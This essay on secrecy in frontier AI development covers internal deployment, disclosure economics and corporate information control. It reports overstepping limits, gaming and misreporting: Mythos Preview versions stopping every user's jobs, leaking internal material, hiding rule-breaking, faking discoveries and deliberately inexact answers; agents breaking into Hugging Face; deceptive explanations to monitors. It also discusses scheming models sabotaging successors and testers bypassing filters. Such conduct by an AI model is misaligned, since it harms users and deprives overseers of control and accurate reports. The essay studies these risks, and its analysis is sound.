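# Lack of transparency in frontier AI development: its risks and the proposed remedies

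## What is kept secret in frontier AI development, and who needs to know it?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies largely decide what outsiders learn about how the models were built, what they can do, how they fail and which safeguards they have. In AI policy, transparency means outsiders' access to accurate information of this kind.

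Understanding a model's inner workings is a different problem from getting developers to disclose what they know. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, and a researcher can have all the numbers without knowing why they produce a given answer. Interpretability research tries to find out why. A developer could publish every document it owns and still be unable to explain why its model deceived a user, or it could have a full explanation and tell nobody. But gaps in a developer's understanding also limit what outsiders can learn from it, because it cannot disclose what it has not found out.

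### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful case because the company documented more of the model's history than is usual.

During training, a developer knows what data and how much computing power it used, which methods worked, and how the model's abilities grew from one saved version to the next. Outsiders usually get a paragraph or two about this, some time later. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, then comments briefly on filtering and web crawling. The account doesn't give the size of the dataset, the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) or the amount of computing power used.

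Anthropic then tested the model. Early signs in training had suggested very strong general capabilities, so for the first time the company kept a new model away from most of its own staff's agentic tools, which let a model act on a computer instead of just answering questions. During the 24-hour delay, a team ran roughly a dozen quick checks for misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. Outsiders see this stage only by invitation, and Anthropic invited some, including government organisations, to test the model before the company published its findings.

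On 24 February 2026 the company opened an early version to widespread use by its staff. This is internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. The gap between what the developer and outsiders know is probably widest at this stage, because the model is doing real work that only the developer can observe. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI employees can at this stage give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents with Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case it posted internal technical material on a public web page against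 the user's wishes.

Anthropic conceded that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged after the 24-hour review, in monitored internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. So some of the most important evidence about a model's safety may appear only after staff have begun to use it, when outsiders have no routine way of seeing it.

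Anthropic published its account on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. It had decided against general release, largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Bloomberg noted at the time, in a story carried in iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, that first impressions of the model therefore came mostly from Anthropic and a few of those partners. After a general release, the public could at least have tried the model.

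Other developers follow much the same path. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, notes that a developer may use a model internally for its whole lifetime and never offer it to the public. According to Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), more than two dozen people with knowledge of internal discussions told the news site Axios that by November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held models far more powerful than their public ones and could not yet assure themselves that these were safe enough for wide release. People at and around both companies were debating whether to stop public releases and keep new models for internal use, which would remove the only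 stage at which outsiders reliably see anything.

Most of what the public learns comes from three kinds of document. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a model and reports its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The one for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and a system that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A behaviour specification states how a developer intends its model to behave. Anthropic's is called a constitution, and OpenAI's is called a model spec.

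Developers write all three themselves and have not always published them on time. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that in spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

### Who needs to know what

A developer can disclose information to the public, to a regulator, or to a trusted third party, meaning an outside organisation that examines a model or company under agreed terms, often confidential ones. The choice matters because much of the resistance to disclosure is to making information public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers tell the public in general terms what work they give their internal models, such as coding or generating training data. Developers would give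 regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive details, including which parts of the training process the models work on and how long they run without human steering.

In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose assessors would get access to some of the same resources as its own researchers. These include saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

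There is still a case for telling the public directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) observes that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms, especially when governments have few resources. Information disclosed only in confidential filings doesn't reach these groups.

The information each group needs depends on the decisions it has to make. According to Bommasani and colleagues, governments use information about developers in three ways. When they buy AI, they need it to check what they are buying. When they write rules, they need to know what developers already do, because otherwise a rule may be unnecessary or miss the actual problem. When they enforce rules, knowing how companies behave helps them decide where to spend a limited budget. Benchmark scores would help somewhat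 with buying but very little with enforcement.

Investors are owed what securities law calls material information, which is information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to put money into a company and at what price. For a frontier developer, this could plausibly include an accident that ends in court or a safety problem that keeps a finished model off the market. Both have happened. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and OpenAI acknowledged that month that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Investors can weigh either fact without knowing the training recipe.

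Users, both individuals and firms, decide whether to rely on a model, for which jobs, and how closely to supervise it. Headline measures can mislead them. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It explained that people give a more capable model harder jobs and watch it less, so its rare failures do more damage. The company urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. A partner who had seen only the improved alignment scores would have had no reason to expect that advice.

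### From publishing to withholding

Technology companies normally keep their work secret, but for some years AI was an exception. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, describes how large companies recruited academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. The standard example of this published research is Google's paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer.

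OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the commercial value of such results clear. In March 2023 the company withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but does not say how much each one mattered. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because sufficiently powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away. In the same months, Google began letting its researchers publish only after it had had a chance to build their findings into products, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

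Two years later the Financial Times reported still stricter vetting at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The report drew on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shares a lot of research, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, along with work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding such results would do little to protect methods from rivals, but it would deprive customers of useful information about the models.

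Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that by 2026 the developers of several of the largest systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had stopped disclosing training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration. But the same companies now publish long system cards, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also volunteered information about their internal operations. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic said its Claude model "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, and that OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents of unexpected or concerning model behaviour. Developers are most consistent in withholding their methods, while they disclose more about risks than they once did but choose when and how to do so.

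### The argument for disclosure

Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They agreed about secrecy, however, and in October they argued against it in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The leading developers say that society should set AI policy democratically, but Ball and Kokotajlo argue that it can't while the public, and even many experts, have no idea what the companies are building. They call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows much more than the others. A misinformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when action is needed. In the worst case, a company builds a world-changing system in near-total secrecy, with perhaps only a few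 senior officials aware of it. Ball and Kokotajlo consider that a concentration of power incompatible with republican government. Their four proposals cover new capabilities, training goals, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and protection for whistleblowers.

Newsom had also asked for expert advice after the veto, and Bommasani and colleagues delivered it in June 2025. They add mainly historical evidence to the argument. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. In both industries, the people with the best evidence had a financial interest in what others believed, and policy came late. Bommasani and colleagues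 said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which have themselves called for transparency.

Put in order, the argument that the two documents share has four premises:

1. Frontier developers know much more than anyone else about their models' capabilities, failures and safeguards.
2. They have reasons to withhold some of what they know.
3. When they withhold it, investors, regulators, users and the public make worse decisions.
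4. Disclosure would improve those decisions at an acceptable cost.

If all four hold, developers should disclose more than they do, whether by choice or because a law requires it.

The first premise is the least controversial, but developers' own knowledge is limited too. Anthropic knew more about Mythos Preview than outsiders did, yet the model's conduct still surprised it. No disclosure rule could have made the company reveal in February what it learned in March. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders must be able to investigate for themselves as well as read what companies publish. The second premise does not require bad faith. A developer may keep quiet to protect a trade secret, to avoid teaching criminals how to misuse a model, or to spare itself embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell these motives apart.

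The third matters more, but the tobacco case supports it less than it first appears. Independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and the US Surgeon General officially recognized the link in 1964. Much of the later harm came from a campaign to make people doubt public evidence. Secrecy about the companies' own findings made that campaign easier, but it is hard to say how many smokers would have quit if those findings had been public. The working group concedes that transparency alone is insufficient and also wants independent verification.

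Both documents are optimistic about the fourth premise. In their TIME article, Ball and Kokotajlo propose that a developer announce that a model has reached a major new capability without explaining how, which would leave most trade secrets intact. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI companies are still so far from the best available balance between openness and its drawbacks that they could give outsiders more information while losing little or nothing. That claim describes the industry in 2025, and it need not hold for every piece of information or every recipient. For example, the details of an unpatched security flaw could be far too dangerous to publish but quite safe to give to a regulator.

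## How can secrecy let a serious risk go unnoticed?

Sometimes a company knows about a danger that the rest of the world doesn't, and it could fix this by disclosing what it knows. Other times nobody knows about the danger, partly because too few people have had a chance to look. Even full disclosure by the company wouldn't reveal a danger of this kind, so more people need to look for it.

### Known inside, unknown outside

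Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into ordinary company networks. Even if the developer never lies about this, keeping quiet for a while means that it alone decides how much protection is enough, with a product to sell and rivals to worry about. The people who run the networks would hurry their security updates if they knew, but they keep to their usual schedule. Nobody outside can point out that the safeguards look too weak for such a model. If the model then misbehaves, or somebody steals it, much of the damage falls on people who had no say.

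Outsiders may have to wait to learn that a capability exists, and they may have to wait again before they can test it themselves. The length of the delay depends on which of these is measured.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, with no tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems, and only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. Alexander Wei of OpenAI added, in a thread copied onto Simon Willison's blog, that the company did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months". Outsiders therefore heard about the capability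 quickly but could not examine it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted that the approach behind it remained unclear. On 27 November, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2025) reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model of the same standard for anybody to download.

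Anthropic publicly described Mythos Preview 42 days after wide internal use of the model began. A very small group of outsiders got access sooner, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company had never formally planned to make that version generally available.

A famous result from late 2026 also came from a model that the public could not use. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof appeared in November, and Axios still described the model as unreleased on November 24. By then, at most about three weeks had passed since the proof, but the model must have existed inside Anthropic for some time before it.

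Developers have previously waited months or longer to release finished models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it available only in early 2024. Developers now also have strong models that they do not intend to release at all. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, which its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time, so an unreleased model need not be much more capable than a public one.

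*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of doing AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant thought that a company would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models that had learned from it. Customers would then be testing a weaker model than the one the company kept.

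Even when a developer mentions a problem, outsiders may not learn enough to act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a newsletter writer in August that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That phrase is worrying, but it is too vague for a hospital or a regulator to know which behaviour to prepare for.

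### Models that help build their successors

Anthropic told Axios that a model is not automatically safe because it stays internal, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. One reason is that the company may be using the model to help build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of public release, because what a company does with its current models determines which products exist later, and when.

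Models already do a large share of the work. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, and OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a flawed model writes the code, prepares the training data or runs the experiments for its successor, it could pass on its flaw or introduce a new one. It could do this subtly, as in Transformer's example of a model that fudges some numbers or steers researchers towards dead ends. The successor then does more of the work, and produces more than engineers can read. An outsider who tests the finished product doesn't see any of this history.

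Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research (one of the organisations OpenAI later invited to assess its models), describe how a company might unknowingly hand its research to a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Inside the company, such a model could have computing power, source code and permission to change the code, and it could gather more resources as it worked. They also expect safeguards to be weaker on models used inside the company than on those released to customers, because safeguards often make a model less capable, researchers sometimes need versions without them, and a company has less commercial reason to polish something customers will never see.

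In the other scenario, a company acquires great economic and political power before any government notices. For about a decade, outsiders have been able to follow the rate of AI progress in public and make rough forecasts from it. If a company secretly used automated research to speed up its progress, the public record would no longer show how fast the technology was moving.

Acharya and Delaney focus more on security in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A hidden model may be months ahead of any public model, so a foreign government would gain more by stealing it than by waiting to steal the public version. A saboteur who tampered with a model that trains other models could corrupt every later generation, and a model can also go wrong without sabotage.

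Acharya and Delaney don't expect competition to fix weak security. The strongest protection would be too expensive for a single company and would slow its work. Some of the benefit would also go to rivals, for instance when one company repairs software that they all use. Good security takes a long time to build, so a company that starts only after a breach has probably started too late. Outsiders can't push for better protection either, since they mostly don't know how good it is. Google claimed in its document for Gemini 2.5 to be aligned with the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but Acharya and Delaney could not say exactly where each of the leading companies stood. They want the government to see more information about the companies' security, without exposing it to rivals and foreign adversaries.

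Much of this was guesswork in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because no public evidence showed what internal models had access to. Later evidence supports them fairly well on safeguards. Anthropic reports that the worst incidents with Mythos Preview involved early versions, which its staff used before the company had applied some of its most effective training against such behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's August risk report, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of internal agents and new controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

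The evidence for scheming is much weaker. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hide that they had broken a rule. When asked to find security flaws in software in an isolated test environment, they occasionally inserted flaws and then presented them as discoveries. But Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running deception, and the company was fairly confident that the models were trying to finish their tasks by unacceptable means. A model that was good at scheming would evade the monitoring, so this finding doesn't rule scheming out. Still, the idea that a flawed model would corrupt its successor remains a prediction.

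Releasing a model would not reveal what it does inside the company. Customers who know a model well from using it might have no idea that it also prepares training data for its successor. Charnock and colleagues therefore define an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as writing training code or running safety tests, rather than by whether the public can use it.

### Dangers nobody has seen

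A flaw may appear only in unusual conditions, such as a job that runs for many hours on a networked computer. A small team tests the model briefly, mostly in other conditions, and finds nothing. The company then gives the model more freedom because the tests found no problem. Its system card could omit the danger even if everything in it is true.

Testers can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves independently in a fraction *p* of its responses, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's responses. At exactly 0.01%, a tester who reads 1,000 responses has slightly less than a 10% chance of seeing one, and needs to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, so a tester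 would need at least about three million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one. Small trials with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, as one would expect at these rates.

Real responses are not independent, and a tester who knows what triggers a behaviour can provoke it far sooner, but the tester has to think of the behaviour first. An early version of Mythos Preview came across the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate, because that would reveal what it had done. A regulator can ask a developer about biological weapons because people have worried about them for years. Regulators would have been very unlikely to include a question about this sort of deliberate inaccuracy on an official form before anyone had seen it.

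A regulator may also not know to ask about some models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* calls this a circular problem, because regulators need information to oversee companies, but only oversight could force companies to provide it. A law can partly solve this by requiring companies to report which models they use internally, but it can't make them report behaviour they haven't noticed.

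Caution can make problems harder to find. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the model's worst behaviour, and Anthropic later gave three reasons. Only a small group could use the model, which limited the harm it could do but also the variety of tasks it received. The automated tester had trouble imitating very long sessions, and the deadline encouraged staff to concentrate on the most blatant failures. Anthropic still considered the review worthwhile and planned to repeat it with improvements.

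Outsiders have found flaws that developers missed. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also describe how British and American government testers got access to non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests, and found several ways round them. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Because these testers could try things themselves, they did not depend on asking the right question.

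Testing a model with a different method can also change how safe it appears. Mythos Preview had good alignment scores, but when external evaluators started it off with a record in which it already appeared to be sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. The UK's AI Security Institute later recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

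Outsiders sometimes find a weakness in a developer's reasoning rather than in its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It also considered evidence that appeared later.

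These examples are good evidence that outside testing can find real flaws, but they don't reliably indicate how often it does, because the testers generally needed the developer's cooperation and tests that find nothing attract little attention. They also can't show how many flaws remain at companies that invite no outside testers.

### Which risks would outside knowledge have reduced?

Telling outsiders about a risk helps most when they are the ones who have to fix it. Many of the people who had to repair the software flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit worked outside Anthropic. Acharya and Delaney suggest using the time before a public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms get early access and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's limited release in April took much the same approach.

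That buffer is short. The research group Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months in overall capability. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before announcing it in April. If an open model matched it six or seven months after the announcement, those six weeks would make up about a sixth of the time between the model's first wide use at Anthropic and the arrival of an open equivalent. An earlier, private warning to the software's maintainers could have given more defenders some of that time.

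A failure in Anthropic's safeguards is harder to classify. The company uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, and first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. But the filters did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026, by which time there had been 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The public learned of this from the risk report on 14 August. If Anthropic discovered the gap at about the time it closed it, then nobody noticed for eleven months, and only insiders knew for roughly four more. An outside reviewer who asked whether the filters covered all traffic might have prompted someone to check. But if the company had believed that they did, it would have sincerely given the wrong answer. A reviewer with access to the system's records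 would have had a much better chance of finding the gap.

The reckless behaviour of Mythos Preview would probably have come as a surprise anyway, since neither Anthropic's review nor the outside trials had revealed how serious it was. An earlier account could still have alerted other developers, but it might not have achieved much, because a warning about one model does not ensure that another company's tests will catch the next case. Anthropic's description was already public in May, when an unreleased OpenAI model for long-running tasks made headlines for its mathematics, and OpenAI later had to pause that model.

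Wider release would let more people notice serious risks. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will outpace society's ability to understand it and respond, and that release also spreads power more widely. This is a serious objection to the idea that holding a model back is always the careful option. But releasing a model like Mythos Preview would also have given attackers a capability that defenders needed time to prepare for. Giving a larger and more varied group of outside testers access would avoid some of that danger, but they would still need enough time and realistic tasks to see rare failures.

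Some problems would mislead both insiders and outsiders. The November Axios investigation reported that the most advanced internal systems were giving deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. An outside reviewer who relied on those explanations could be misled too. Capability is also getting harder to measure. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. If it had published only those test scores, outsiders would have had little reason to think the model was stronger than the last.

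## Why do developers withhold evidence, and does a duty to disclose help?

A developer whose model does well in safety tests has a reason to publish the results. Economic theory predicts that developers with mediocre results will publish too, because customers would otherwise suspect that the results were worse. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Where unravelling works, a law that compels disclosure has the same outcome as leaving firms to choose, according to Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003).

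Suppose many firms each have a safety score, spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Customers value a firm at its score if it publishes, and at their best guess of the score if it doesn't. If no firm published, customers would guess 50, the average, so any firm that scored above 50 would do better to publish. Once those firms have published, the remaining scores range from 0 to 50 and the guess drops to 25. Every firm above 25 then does better to publish, which lowers the guess to 12.5, and so on until only a firm that scored 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

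If AI worked like this, nobody would need a disclosure law. Customers could treat silence as bad news, and they would be right.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

One reason developers withhold evidence is that disclosing it can hurt their business, for instance by giving away a trade secret. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines what firms that sell AI to governments are willing to reveal. These firms worried about their intellectual property, competitors, and public-records laws that might expose whatever they told an agency.

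The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out the effect of such a cost in 1983. Say that disclosure costs a firm the equivalent of 20 points, and let *t* be the lowest score at which a firm speaks. Silent firms then range from 0 to *t*, so customers value them at *t*/2. A firm that scores exactly *t* must do equally well either way:

*t* − 20 = *t*/2, so *t* = 40.

A firm that scores 39 would be left with 19 if it disclosed its score, but customers value it at 20 if it stays silent. So it stays silent, even though customers assume that silent firms score poorly and are right on average. The score above which firms disclose is always twice the number of points they lose by disclosing. Halving that loss to 10 points would lead firms scoring between 20 and 40 to disclose too, while at a loss of 50 points even a firm with a perfect score would gain nothing by disclosing. This is a good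 argument for letting a trusted third party see sensitive results and publish only its verdict, if the developer loses less that way than through full publication.

Another reason is that customers may not know whether the firm has anything to disclose. Some of the sellers in *Disclosure or Marketing?* had built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and couldn't describe the model's training data because they had never seen it. A buyer would have been wrong to take their silence as a bad sign.

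Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, analysed this problem in 1985. Disclosure now costs nothing, but customers think there is a one-in-four chance that a firm never ran the test, and a firm that didn't test can't prove it. Of every 100 firms, 25 have no result, and their true scores average 50. Of the other 75, those below the threshold *t* keep quiet. There are 0.75*t* of them, with an average score of *t*/2. Customers value every silent firm at the average for the whole silent group, and a firm that scores exactly *t* must again do equally well either way:

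(25 × 50 + 0.75*t* × *t*/2) ÷ (25 + 0.75*t*) = *t*

This simplifies to 3*t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, or (3*t* − 100)(*t* + 100) = 0. The only positive solution is *t* = 33⅓. Firms that score below about 33 therefore stay silent, and customers can't tell them from firms that never tested. In total, fifty firms are silent, and half of them are hiding a bad result.

If *q* is the chance that a firm ran no test, firms can hide scores below 100√*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*). This threshold is about 9 even when *q* is only 1%.

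Dye's result also gives some firms a reason not to test. Customers will value a firm that suspects it would score below 33 at 33 whether it skips the test or hides a bad score. But if it tests, it has paid for the test and holds a record that could leak or turn up in court. A firm with no idea how it would score has a reason to test, because it can publish a good score and hide a bad one. Its expected valuation is about 56 if it tests and 33 if it doesn't.

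A law that made firms publish whatever results they had would remove that advantage. Customers would then know that a silent firm had run no test, and would guess that its score was 50. Any firm that expected to score below 50 would prefer not to test, at least until customers worked out which kinds of firm were skipping the test. So a duty to disclose results may need a duty to test alongside it.

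Ignorance can also create legal risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable as well as by what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court might similarly find a developer negligent for skipping a cheap safety test. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. They cite nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that records of good governance can reduce a company's exposure and make insurance easier to get.

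Bommasani and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, but add that developers with suspect safety practices would be the most exposed to lawsuits. This weakens the case for relying on self-interest, because outsiders most need to see evidence from those developers.

### Where the models fit AI badly

In both models, each firm has one score that it can prove. A frontier developer has hundreds of results, many from tests it designed and ran itself. It can publish a long system card and leave out one bad result, and few readers would notice. It can also word an accurate result so that it misleads. Customers can only suspect the worst of a silent firm if they know what it is withholding.

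The developer may not know its own score either. Dye's model allows for a firm that ran no test, but not for one that ran a test and wrongly trusted the result. This happened to Anthropic when its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the worst behaviour.

In both models, those at the bottom of the range stay silent. But *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary grading scheme for restaurants, found that some of the best A restaurants didn't display their grades, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants displayed theirs to stand out. According to the study, the best restaurants most likely stayed silent to signal confidence. A well-known AI developer might do the same, so outsiders can't always assume that a silent developer has something to hide.

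The most serious mismatch between the economic models and frontier AI is that AI can hurt people who aren't customers. In the economic models, customers care about the score and pay more for a better one. A company that buys a coding model cares whether it will delete the company's files, but has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. Even if customers got every fact they wanted, the market might not reward developers for protecting everyone else.

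Most of these differences make voluntary disclosure less reliable in AI than in the models. But a developer may also disclose information for reasons the models omit, such as pressure from staff or a wish to influence regulation. Anthropic published an unflattering account of Mythos Preview when it could have said much less.

### Controlling the evidence itself

So far the firm has chosen only whether to test and whether to publish. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four ways a company can control what others learn about its risks.

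A company can influence which research gets done and how, which Ezell and Bucknall call information generation. Cigarette makers, for example, funded science that was favorable to cigarettes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI because the technology companies that regulation would affect often conduct or fund the research. This gives them an opportunity to steer it, but funding alone doesn't prove that they have distorted the results.

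A company can also control who sees the findings, both inside and outside the company. Ezell and Bucknall call this information visibility. A drug company could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones, so that a doctor who read every published paper would still be misled. *INDRA* (2026), which presents an AI tool for searching corporate archives, gives a timeline of chemical manufacturers' efforts to suppress evidence that the weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease.

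Even after evidence is public, a company can influence how far people trust it, which Ezell and Bucknall call perceived credibility. The tobacco industry, for example, ran a training programme called the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", which taught employees and allies to deliver its message. A search for the name in the archives returns 2,936 documents. Those connected with the programme included many lawyers, farming organisations and executives from Eastman Kodak, which made material for cigarette filters.

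The remaining practice is to avoid recognising a risk, or to recognise as little of it as possible. Ezell and Bucknall call this "information acknowledgment". *INDRA* recounts that tobacco industry lawyers held seminars on "caution in writing". Lawyers aren't always involved. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while they complied with formal procedures. An AI company could likewise run every test on its list without asking about a problem its engineers already half suspect.

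These precedents show what companies have done under pressure, but they don't establish that AI developers do the same. They also show how much a simple publication rule could miss. A law requiring a developer to release its test results would address part of the visibility problem, but the company would still decide which tests to run and what to record.

Ezell and Bucknall therefore list seven kinds of policy. Two would change how evidence is produced, by requiring companies to run particular experiments and by having outsiders assess risks. Better scientific oversight would make the findings easier to trust. Limits on confidentiality and protection for whistleblowers would help findings reach people outside the company. The other two would change liability and immunity rules and expand legal privileges. An expanded privilege could, for example, let a company investigate its own failures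 without handing its findings to people who might sue it. This could encourage testing, but it could also keep the results from outsiders, so its effect would depend heavily on the details.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Whether compulsory disclosure changes what companies do is partly an empirical question, and other industries have been subject to it for longer than AI has. Perhaps the most famous study of its effects is about restaurants.

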